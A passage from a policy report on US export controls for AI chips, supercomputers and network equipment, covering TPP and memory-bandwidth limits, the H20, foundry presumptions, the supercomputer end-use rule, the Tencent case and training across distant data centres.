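Neither formula accounts for memory, although memory often determines how fast a chip can run a trained model. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token.

A single chip running a 70-billion-parameter model for one user, with each parameter stored in one byte, must read 70 gigabytes to generate each token. An H100, with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, can do this at most 48 times a second. An H20 can do it up to 57 times, so it is faster for this job despite having less than a sixth of the H100's TPP. Each token also takes about 140 billion arithmetic operations, but both chips could do these many times faster than their memory can supply the parameters.

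The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for every user's next token. In this simplified example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. Training and reading long prompts also depend heavily on arithmetic, so the H100 is much better at both. But long conversations add to the memory load, because the chip must also read stored data about each user's earlier text. The H20 is therefore weak for training but useful for running models.

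Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. As arithmetic speed outgrows memory, TPP, which leaves out memory, becomes a less accurate guide to how fast a chip can run a model.

In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), BIS added HBM that buyers obtain separately to the control list as 3A090.c. The control applies to memory with a "memory bandwidth density" of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, calculated by dividing the bandwidth of a stack or package by its area. This limit is well below the density of modern HBM but well above that of ordinary memory. An HBM3 stack running at the standard 819 gigabytes per second, with an area of about 110 square millimetres, has a density of about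 7.4. A typical graphics memory chip for gaming cards supplies 64 gigabytes per second from a package of about 168 square millimetres, for a density below 0.4.

The definition covers any dynamic memory that exceeds this density, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard, so a Chinese buyer could not avoid the control by ordering a slightly non-standard stack. The control applies to exports to Macau and Country Group D:5, and it mainly affects companies such as Huawei that need HBM for their own AI chips.

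Paragraph .c does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Without that exclusion, the memory rule would have covered every AI chip that uses HBM, including those BIS had deliberately left below its processing limits. The H20 therefore remained outside both the published chip limits and the new memory limit, even though it carried 96 gigabytes of HBM.

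The US government closed this route in April 2025 without changing the list. BIS can tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular goods, and Nvidia told investors on 15 April that it had received such a notice on 9 April. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia said the government was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company took a charge of about $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

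The notice restored interconnect speed, a criterion BIS had dropped in 2023, and added memory bandwidth. This correction was sensible because the H20 had full-speed H100 links as well as fast memory. But the notice set the limit by reference to one company's product, in a letter that rival manufacturers could not consult. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026), which moved chips such as Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review, instead sets published limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth.

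### When a factory makes chips for someone else

The formulas work only if somebody knows the chip's speed and reports it honestly, which does not always happen when one company designs a chip and another makes it. A foundry (contract manufacturer) such as TSMC or Samsung receives the circuit layout and may have to rely on the designer to say what the finished chip can do. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC in a Huawei AI processor, although Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019. By then TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose chip reportedly matched the die. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

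BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof, with compliance required from 31 January. A foundry must now presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres unless it can show otherwise. The presumption covers chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. It also binds the outside firms that package and test chips (OSAT companies), but not later sellers of the same chip.

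The January 2025 rule gave foundries and packaging firms three ways to rebut the presumption:

- **An approved or authorised designer.** The designer supplies a data sheet or statement giving a TPP and density below the limits of 3A090.a. BIS lists approved designers by name. Authorised designers qualify mainly by having their headquarters in Taiwan or one of certain partner countries, having no Chinese parent, and agreeing to provide information that the foundry passes to BIS.
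- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and states that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **Packaging by an approved company.** A packaging firm on a BIS list makes the same statement about the transistor count.

The foundry cannot rely on assurances from the end user. Transistor count is a rough substitute for TPP, but the foundry can estimate it for itself by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. A process that fits 90 million would reach the limit of 30 billion on a die of about 333 square millimetres. BIS acknowledges that this method tends to overestimate. It gives about 74 billion transistors for the A100, which has 54 billion. If the estimate is close to the limit, the foundry can get a more exact count from the layout file.

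The transistor count is useful because large AI chips are far above the limit and most phone processors are below it. But it does not separate AI chips from large network or graphics chips, and a designer could divide an AI processor into pieces that each stay under 30 billion transistors. The rule counts all the dies in the final package together to prevent some of this, but a buyer can still connect many separate packages.

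The November 2026 rule removed both transistor-count routes for designers that are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). Only the route through an approved or authorised designer remains. According to the article, by a Korean journalist, BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in South-East Asia, keeping each chip below the transistor limit, and having a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make it. BIS said that the change gives the US government oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

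The change is severe for a small design firm in Malaysia. Malaysian firms cannot be authorised designers, so a locally owned company must get onto BIS's list of approved designers or have the foundry obtain a licence. That applies even if its chip is for cars or mobile phones and has a tenth of the computing power of an H20. According to the same article, small firms without approved status had been the main users of the transistor-count routes. The article also predicted that Samsung's foundry and South Korea's packaging companies would suffer. Six of the 24 approved packaging firms are Korean.

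The effect on China itself may be larger. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources as saying that TSMC would halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences. Chinese designers would mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. Chips made this way can still do AI work, but they need much more silicon and electricity to do the same amount.

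The remaining route also has a deadline. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave authorised designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approved status, after the original date of 13 April proved too early for both the companies and the agency. An applicant keeps its authorised status for 180 days. If BIS takes longer than that to decide, a legitimate designer could lose its means of rebutting the presumption.

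### Gaming chips

Gaming GPUs do much the same arithmetic as AI chips, and many have a high performance density because they pack a lot of computing power into a moderately sized die. BIS exempts them from 3A090 if they are not designed or marketed for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800. The exemption also applies to computers, so installing such a chip in a gaming PC does not make the PC a controlled computer.

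Nvidia's most powerful gaming card of 2022, the RTX 4090, exceeded the threshold with a TPP of about 5,280. Exporters could still send it to China under Notified Advanced Computing, but Nvidia also made a slower version for the Chinese market, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The RTX 4090 D has a performance density of about 7.7, so it would fall under 3A090.a if Nvidia marketed it for data centres.

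There are technical reasons for treating gaming cards more leniently. They use ordinary graphics memory, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as slower and cheaper than HBM, and recent models lack the fast links that connect data-centre GPUs. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and about 1 terabyte per second of bandwidth, a quarter of the H20's. Thousands of these cards would be a poor substitute for a cluster of H100s, but a few dozen are adequate for the smaller specialised models that CNAS examined, and a buyer can put them in a data centre even if they are marketed for gaming.

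The marketing test is therefore the weakest part of the definition, because it relies on the seller's intention even though the harm depends on how the buyer uses the chip. But removing the test would subject many consumer cards to export controls, so the present exemption is a reasonable compromise if the aim is to prevent very large training runs.

### Fixed and moving limits

The 4,800 limit has stayed the same since October 2022, while the best chips have improved quickly. The B200's TPP is 7.5 times the limit. If performance continues to double every 1.43 years, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic, the best chip's TPP will be about 85 times the limit five years after the B200.

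The study also estimates that the performance gap between restricted and available chips was 23.6 times under the earlier rules and is 3.54 times after the recent policy change. The gap shrank by a factor of 6.7, which is also how much faster the H200 is than the H20, so the lower estimate seems to count the H200 as available to China. It therefore applies if licences are granted freely. The H200 is still controlled, and the gap is as wide as before for a buyer whose application BIS refuses.

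Both figures compare arithmetic on single chips, so they can overstate or understate the practical gap. A B200 has 15 times the TPP of an H20 but only twice its memory bandwidth, so the difference in running a model may be much smaller than 15-fold. But a buyer who makes up for a 23.6-fold gap with more chips must also pay for the extra servers, links and electricity, and will lose some performance to communication between the chips.

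Whether the limit should rise over time depends on its purpose. If officials fear a particular weapon, the limit should stay where it is, because progress in American chips does not make that weapon less dangerous. If they want to preserve a lead, they could keep a constant ratio between the best chip and the best exportable one, which would let the limit rise with the technology. A rising limit would also keep exporters' ordinary products from falling under the control as computing improves.

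Performance density makes that last problem worse, because better manufacturing raises a chip's density even when its computing power stays the same. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,700 and a die of 400 square millimetres has a density of 4.25 and falls under paragraph .b. If a newer process shrinks the die to 280 square millimetres without changing the TPP, the density rises to 6.1 and the chip moves into paragraph .a.

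A worked example weakens the case for a moving limit. If BIS had raised the 4,800 limit every year in line with the growth in 16-bit speed, the limit would have reached about 33,000 by October 2026. That is more than twice the TPP of an H100 or H200 and close to that of a B200. China could then have bought, without a licence, almost everything the controls were meant to withhold. Raising the limit automatically at that rate would preserve a relative gap but allow Chinese developers to accumulate a very large absolute amount of computing.

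BIS has tried a slower schedule in the foundry presumption. For chips without HBM, the transistor limit rises from 30 billion to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, although the text published in February 2025 gives no figure for 2028. The increase averages about 7 per cent a year between 2025 and 2029, far less than the growth in chip performance. The schedule gives designers time to plan, and the higher limits exclude chips with HBM, which matter most for AI. The same approach would suit the gaming exemption better than the limits for data-centre chips, because consumer cards will keep passing 4,800 as they improve, and a somewhat higher limit is less risky when they lack HBM and fast links.

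## Controlling whole computers and supercomputers

A limit on individual chips does not stop a buyer from combining many permitted chips into one powerful machine. American officials dealt with a version of this problem long before AI chips existed, because until 2022 their main limits on computing power applied to finished computers.

### From a single Cray to clusters

In the 1980s supercomputers were so rare that governments negotiated over individual units. India wanted one to forecast the monsoon, and in 1987 the United States agreed to supply a Cray X-MP/14 after declining to sell the more powerful X-MP/24. The conditions barred using it for nuclear weapons work or code-breaking and provided for monitoring of its use. In 1988 India also founded its own supercomputer centre, C-DAC, which within about three years had built a machine from commercial processors working in parallel.

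Safeguards of this kind continued after the Cold War. Under BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), anyone applying to export a high-performance computer, or parts for upgrading an existing machine, to a country such as China had to attach a security plan signed by the end user. Compliance was difficult to check. GAO told the Senate in May 2000 that inspectors could confirm where a computer was, but that their visits did not normally establish how it was being used.

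For everyday sales, officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which an exporter calculated from a computer's specifications. From January 1996 they also sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, while Tier 4 countries, which included Iran and Iraq, could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Israel were in Tier 3, where military buyers faced a lower limit than civilian ones.

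Exporters had to determine what kind of buyer they were selling to. After unlicensed sales to Russia and to a military user in China, Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling high-performance computers to countries of concern, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. If any reviewing department objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

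The table shows how the Tier 3 limits rose. The figures up to August 2000 and for 2002 come from GAO. The others come from *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), issued by BIS under its former name, the Bureau of Export Administration; the 2006 rule; and BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review* (2016).

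| Date | Level above which a computer for China needed a licence |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit, explained below) |
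| September 2016 | 12.5 weighted teraflops, up from 8.0 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in the six years to January 2002, doubling about every 15 months, because ordinary processors kept getting faster. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, more than the 1996 limit for a whole computer going to a military buyer. Manufacturers expected to sell eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS early the next year, and the President set the new limit just above that, at 28,000.

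GAO objected that the government was relaxing the limits based on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce next, rather than what they had sold. The limits were also rising above the performance of computers with known military uses. Engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and submarine designers had used a 21,000-MTOPS machine to simulate how sound travels through structures and water.

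Clusters were a bigger problem than faster chips. By May 1999, people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the President set the following year. Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". In December 2000, GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective. However, officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. Free scheduling software has since removed most of this difficulty.

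### Adjusted peak performance

BIS abandoned MTOPS in 2006. The old formula counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors did well, and so overstated their scientific capability by as much as a factor of two. It also failed to separate off-the-shelf machines from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers and which BIS considered more important for national security. The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only 64-bit arithmetic:

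APP = 0.9 × 64-bit speed of vector processors + 0.3 × 64-bit speed of other processors

The 2006 limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a decimal point) per second. Under the weighting, the limit allowed an ordinary cluster of up to 2.5 teraflops but a vector machine of only about 0.83. BIS chose this level partly because Chinese clusters of commodity parts already appeared on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President had again not given Congress everything the law required to justify the change.

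The APP limit remains in entry 4A003 of the control list. A commenter on the 2022 chip rule put it at 29 weighted teraflops and said it would soon rise to 70. APP is a poor guide to AI capability because it measures 64-bit arithmetic, while AI depends mostly on 8- and 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's H20 performs only about 1 teraflop at 64 bits, so with the 0.3 weight the eight chips in a server contribute about 2.4 weighted teraflops. Eight H100s contribute about 161, because Nvidia also designed that chip for scientific work. Nvidia's later B300 is a much faster AI chip than the H100 but performs little more than 1 teraflop at 64 bits, so eight of them would also be far below the limit.

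### The three current tools

Entry 4A090 applies to any computer, computer assembly or component that contains a controlled chip, whatever the machine's total power. One commenter complained that a single such chip would bring a whole civilian product under control. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the rule to prevent evasion, but confirmed that the entry applies only to general-purpose computers, so it does not cover, for example, a DNA-sequencing machine.

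The supercomputer end-use rule depends on what the buyer is building, so it can cover a server full of H20s even though 4A090 and 4A003 do not. A seller needs a licence if it knows that an item will be used to develop, build, install, operate, maintain or repair a supercomputer in China. In 2023 BIS extended the rule to Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5. The rule covers chips that perform as few as 8 trillion operations per second, which includes practically every modern AI chip. No licence exceptions apply, even for spare parts for a machine that the owner bought lawfully before October 2022. A matching foreign direct product rule covers many items made abroad.

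BIS presumes it will deny a licence application unless the end user is headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. It expected the end-use rule to produce only five extra applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new controls on chips and computers. A Chinese buyer has little reason to declare a supercomputer project if BIS will probably refuse the licence.

The Entity List avoids measurement altogether by naming the organisations that build and run the machines. BIS added them in three groups:

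- **February 2015:** the National University of Defense Technology and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, over suspected nuclear weapons work.
- **June 2019:** the server maker Sugon, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, and the chip designer Higon with two related companies, over exascale computing and military ties.
- **April 2021:** the supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and the chip designers Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center, over support for China's military modernisation or its weapons of mass destruction programmes.

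All 16 were among the 28 organisations whose terms BIS tightened in October 2022. The earlier listings did little to restrict processors made outside the United States. Under the tightened terms, a foreign factory that uses American technology generally needs a licence to make a processor for Phytium.

### How many chips make a supercomputer

The regulations define a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak performance of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a space of no more than 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is 1,000 teraflops. BIS gives the example of a room with 6,400 square feet of floor and racks 6.5 feet high.

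The number of chips needed depends on what counts as 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's AI chips support a format called TF32, which has the range of a 32-bit number but keeps only 19 bits of each input when multiplying. TF32 arithmetic is much faster than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The table uses Nvidia's speeds without sparsity.

| Chip | Type of arithmetic | Teraflops per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
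| H100 | 64-bit | 67 | 1,493 |
| H100 | Ordinary 32-bit | 67 | 2,986 |
| H100 | TF32 | 495 | 405 |
| H20 | 64-bit | 1 | 100,000 |
| H20 | Ordinary 32-bit | 44 | 4,546 |
| H20 | TF32 | 74 | 2,703 |

A system qualifies once it reaches either limit. If TF32 counts as single precision, 405 H100s or 2,703 H20s are enough; if not, it takes 1,493 H100s or 4,546 H20s. The definition uses the term "single-precision (32-bit)", which normally means FP32, so an exporter could reasonably leave TF32 out. A regulator concerned about AI would want to include TF32 because it is the faster format for training.

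### The Tencent case

The best-known accusation under the rule depends on this choice. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the Chinese company Tencent had probably broken the supercomputer rule with H20s, which fell below the limits for individual chips. The institute counted TF32, which put the rule's threshold at about 2,700 H20s.

The institute's evidence was indirect. Tencent's published code for a language model called Hunyuan-Large mentioned H20s, and an independent analysis also concluded that Tencent had trained the model on them. Training reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which the institute calculated would have taken 2,700 H20s four to nine months, depending on how efficiently Tencent used them. DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in less than two months, so the institute thought Tencent had probably used a larger cluster.

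The volume condition would not have exempted Tencent. The institute estimates that 2,703 H20s fill 338 servers in 85 racks and take up about 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles. The same layout with 4,546 chips would take up about 25,400 cubic feet, still well within the limit.

The rest of the argument is weaker. Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took, and DeepSeek's speed is not evidence of Tencent's. The instructions that mentioned H20s covered only fine-tuning, a later stage that needs far less computing. If TF32 does not count, Tencent could have used up to 4,545 chips without reaching the limit, and by the institute's method training would then have taken only about two to five months. The institute made the same accusation about DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. These provide about 1,010 petaflops in TF32 but only about 137 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so that case also depends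 on whether TF32 counts.

The institute's argument about future sales was stronger. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly ordered H20s worth at least $16 billion, or about 1.3 million chips. To stay below 2,700 chips per cluster, the three companies would have had to build at least 494 separate clusters. Even with the higher limit of 4,545, they would have needed nearly 300. A possible defence is that H20s are mostly for running models, and servers that each answer different users are not really one machine. But the definition refers to theoretical capacity, so a fast network that lets the servers work together may be enough to meet it.

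The institute reported that Tencent did not reply. Nvidia disclosed the H20 licence notice shortly afterwards, and the institute treated the notice as confirmation that the exports broke the rule. But BIS can send such a notice whenever it sees an "unacceptable risk" of a prohibited use, so the notice was not a finding against Tencent.

### Several halls and unknown totals

An operator could also try to avoid the definition of a supercomputer by spreading out the machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts the empty floor between racks and the adjacent floors of a multi-storey system as part of the machine's volume. In 2023 BIS added that a supercomputer typically has thousands of cores working in parallel in one location over a fast interconnect, and that computers joined over the internet across long distances do not qualify. Two halls on one campus fall somewhere between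 a single location and computers joined over long distances.

A company could put 2,500 H20s in each of two halls. Counting TF32, each hall would have 185 petaflops, for a total of 370. In the institute's layout, each hall's racks form a block about 106 feet long, 19 feet wide and 7 feet high. If the blocks stand end to end, more than about 100 feet apart, a box around both exceeds 41,600 cubic feet. Light in optical fibre crosses that distance in less than a fifth of a microsecond, so the gap would hardly slow a training job. The company could argue that it has two permitted computers, even though it uses them as one.

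If the whole system must fit inside the 41,600-cubic-foot limit, a very large cluster is exempt because it is too big. In the same layout, 10,000 H20s would take up about 56,600 cubic feet. The institute avoids this result by reading the definition as a density, so that a system qualifies if any 41,600 cubic feet of it contains 200 petaflops. This interpretation fits the purpose of the rule much better, but BIS could remove the doubt by dropping the volume test and counting all the chips that share a fast network on one site.

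Even if "supercomputer" were perfectly defined, a seller might not know how large the finished system will be. A commenter warned BIS in 2022 that a Chinese operator could sign an end-user statement, buy a computer below the limit, and quietly expand it later with other suppliers' parts. The commenter asked for a public list of known supercomputer sites. BIS promised to keep adding names to the Entity List and said that exporters need only assess information that reaches them in the normal course of business. It encouraged exporters to collect end-user statements but did not expect one from every computer user in China.

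The rule is therefore much easier to apply to one large order than to many small ones. Nvidia could hardly overlook 1.3 million chips going to three companies, but a distributor selling 500 at a time might never learn that they all went to the same data hall. The Institute for Progress suggested that, to be certain, a supplier might have to inspect the sites in person and ask for an account of every chip, including the performance and volume of each cluster. A Chinese customer hiding military work would probably refuse.

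### What happened to the Chinese machines

The 2015 listing stopped the National University of Defense Technology from getting the newer Intel accelerators it had planned to fit to Tianhe-2. The university designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and finished the upgrade later than planned. By 2018 Tianhe-2 reached 61.4 petaflops on the standard Top500 test, up from 33.9.

The Wuxi centre's Sunway TaihuLight ranked first in the Top500 in June 2016, at 93 petaflops. Its processors came from the Shanghai design centre that BIS listed in 2021. The Sunway programme was well under way before the 2015 listing, so the controls did not start China's effort to replace American processors, but they gave it another reason to continue.

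By 2021 China was widely reported to have two exascale machines, Tianhe-3 and a new Sunway system that succeeded TaihuLight. Each had about ten times the 64-bit performance threshold in the later American definition of a supercomputer. Researchers using the Sunway machine won that year's Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. The operators did not submit either machine to the Top500, so the ranking cannot show how much the measures of 2021 and 2022 slowed later Chinese systems.

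## Controlling network equipment and high-speed links

Anyone who makes up for weak chips by using more of them depends on the links between the chips. "High-speed network" can mean the links inside a rack, the links between servers in one data centre, or the fibre and broadband that connect distant places. These types of link differ so much in speed and manufacturer that a control suited to one may be useless for another.

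### Typical speeds

Nvidia connects the GPUs inside a rack with a system called NVLink. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists its speed as 1.8 terabytes per second per GPU in the GB300 rack and 3.6 in the newer Vera Rubin rack. These figures count both directions, so a Vera Rubin GPU can send 1.8 terabytes per second, or 14,400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). The same GPU's connection to other racks runs at 1,600 Gbit/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

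Long-distance links vary most in speed. A home connection may upload at 0.06 Gbit/s and a business connection at 10 Gbit/s. Large companies build their own networks. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes Microsoft as saying that the network between its AI data centres carries up to 400,000 Gbit/s in total.

The table shows how long one link takes to send 200 gigabytes, the size of one set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter.

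| Link | Speed in one direction (Gbit/s) | Time to send 200 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a Vera Rubin rack, per GPU | 14,400 | 0.11 seconds |
| Between Vera Rubin racks, per GPU | 1,600 | 1 second |
| Slower data-centre link | 400 | 4 seconds |
| Business internet connection | 10 | 160 seconds |
| Home broadband upload | 0.06 | 7.4 hours |

In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates at every step, and a step may take only a few seconds. If the chips calculate for 5 seconds and then wait for the exchange to finish, they spend 3 per cent of the time calculating with a 10 Gbit/s link and 56 per cent with a 400 Gbit/s link. Real data centres do much better because they use many links at once and their chips keep calculating during the transfer.

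Links inside a rack have to be the fastest because developers often split a single multiplication among the chips there. Those chips must then exchange results at every layer, or stage, of the model's calculation. Chips in different racks can exchange less because they can hold different layers, or whole copies of the model that work on different data. Between sites, the simplest method is to keep a full copy of the model at each site and combine the updates once per training step.

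Distance also causes a delay that extra bandwidth cannot remove. A signal needs about 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres of fibre. If an 80-layer model were split between two sites that far apart, with four exchanges per layer, signal travel would add at least 1.6 seconds to each step. Conventional training assumes delays of less than 10 microseconds, according to *Agora* (2026), which proposes a method for training over the internet.

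### Experiments in training across distant sites

With good enough links, conventional training methods already work over long distances. Nvidia trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on about 3,000 GPUs divided between two data centres some 1,000 kilometres apart. Training ran at more than 96 per cent of the speed of a single site.

Researchers have also found ways to manage with much slower links. In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model, and a central program merges the results. The method divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one per step, so each piece is synchronised only every 24 steps. The chips keep computing during the transfer. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also reports that compressing the updates from 16 bits per value to 4 raised a small model's error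 by only 0.09 per cent, while compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent.

For the 100-billion-parameter model in the table, sending one piece in 24 at a quarter of the size would cut each exchange from 200 gigabytes to about 2.1. A 10 Gbit/s link could carry that in 1.7 seconds instead of 160.

Google tested the method on a 12-billion-parameter model, using eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. The company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives the link speed as 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was about as fast as with all the chips in one data centre, and more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links. The researchers call the second comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a conventional run would have reserved more bandwidth. In other tests, on models of up to 9 billion parameters, the method matched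 conventional training in quality. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model as large as those leading companies now train.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the public internet with up to 20 participants at a time, each using at least eight Nvidia B200s. Participants trained separately for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were calculating about 94.5 per cent of the time. Each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, at 2 bits each, and saved the rest for later rounds. The finished model did about as well on standard tests as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023.

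The paper gives the participants' connections as 0.5 Gbit/s for downloads and 0.11 Gbit/s for uploads, which is hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. At the stated compression, an update is about 2 gigabytes and would take 143 seconds to upload at 0.11 Gbit/s. Downloading 19 other updates in 70 seconds would need more than 4 Gbit/s. The real connections may therefore have been faster than stated, but even 4 Gbit/s is within the range of Google's test and ordinary for a data centre.

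The experiment was also small. The model took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token of training text. That is roughly a thousandth of what xAI's Grok 4 needed in 2025. The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap for earlier internet-trained models in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). It calculates that the computing used by such projects has been growing 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for the largest models, and would take five and a half years to catch up if both rates held. Epoch doubts the projects can gather enough chips this decade. Infrequent exchanges between sites also reduce the model's quality. In one study, dividing the work among eight sites reduced quality as much as losing a third of the computing would.

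Export officials have more reason to think about a large company with several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* designs a network for 23 American sites totalling 10 gigawatts, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Training a model of 72 trillion parameters by conventional methods would require each link to carry 6 million Gbit/s, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. The fibre and switches would still cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres, and synchronisation would add at most 5 per cent to the training time. Permits for so many sites would probably be a greater obstacle than the network.

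A limit on broadband would therefore do little to stop AI training. It would have to cover connections of only a few gigabits per second to block the slower methods, and a company that can afford to train the largest models can also afford private fibre. Chinese hardware is already used to train models across data centres. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes training on 64 of Huawei's Ascend chips in three data centres, using Huawei's own software.

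The experiments give regulators a reason to count chips across connected sites instead of building by building. The remote-access rule of November 2026 calls such sites "linked data centers", a term the next section explains.

### Fibre for the Soviet Union and switches for Hua Mei

During the Cold War, the Western allies restricted telecommunications exports for a different reason. They coordinated their controls through CoCom, a committee of Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom limited the fibre-optic systems its members could sell to the Soviet Union, in large part to preserve the West's ability to eavesdrop. Western agencies could intercept microwave and satellite links from far away, whereas tapping a fibre generally requires access to the cable. In 1990, as CoCom was lifting controls on many other goods, the US government still refused to let the American telephone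 company US West and its partners lay a fibre-optic line across the Soviet Union.

The limits ended soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. CoCom's members pressed for looser controls after the Cold War, and the committee ended on 31 March 1994. American exporters wanted to sell to China, and in September 1993 a government trade committee recommended freeing exports of computers and telecommunications products. Exporters also faced foreign competition, and one company complained that foreign firms were already offering China SDH equipment, which sends large amounts of data, voice and video over fibre. In 1994 the Commerce Department agreed that China could get this equipment elsewhere in sufficient quantity and quality, and that refusing American licences would therefore achieve nothing.

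That April the department created a general licence called GLX, which let companies sell nearly all dual-use telecommunications equipment to civilian buyers in China without seeking approval first. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, later looked at how officials had chosen the items. The officials had started from notes in the control list about exports that the government would probably approve. The note on SDH equipment for China had limited its capability, but GLX dropped that limit. ATM switches, which direct traffic through a broadband network, qualified because of a note about Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Other departments had less than three weeks to comment, but all approved.

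The Hua Mei sale took place a few months later. Hua Mei was a joint venture in Guangzhou, half owned by SCM Brooks Telecommunications, an American partnership, and half by Galaxy New Technology, a Chinese company. Galaxy's main shareholder was COSTIND, the Chinese military agency that oversaw weapons development, and several of Hua Mei's directors were officers in the armed forces or had direct ties to them. In autumn 1994 AT&T supplied three ATM switches from the United States and four SDH systems from the Netherlands. Hua Mei used them to demonstrate video-conferencing, document sharing and X-ray transmission between hotels.

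AT&T needed no American licence for the switches if Hua Mei was a civilian user. The company itself decided that Hua Mei qualified, after looking at the hotels, their customers and the purpose of the demonstration. It did not ask the Commerce Department and was not required to. The regulations did not define a civilian user or set a limit on military ownership.

The seven pieces of equipment in a few hotels were not a major military advance, but the same gap applied to much larger orders. Defense Department officials told GAO that China's armed forces wanted ATM and SDH equipment and could use it to improve command and control. They added that the armed forces used the public telephone network and would benefit as it improved. Checks on individual buyers could not have prevented that benefit. By 1996 joint ventures in China were making SDH equipment, so restoring the old limits would have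 come too late.

### Current controls

Category 5 of the control list still covers telecommunications, but it places few restrictions on ordinary broadband. Its strictest entry, 5A001, covers specialised equipment such as frequency-hopping radios, jammers and certain surveillance systems. Most other transmission and switching equipment falls under 5A991, which requires a licence for only a few countries, though separate rules restrict sales to military users in China. Routers and switches that encrypt traffic come under the second part of the category, and many qualify for a licence exception.

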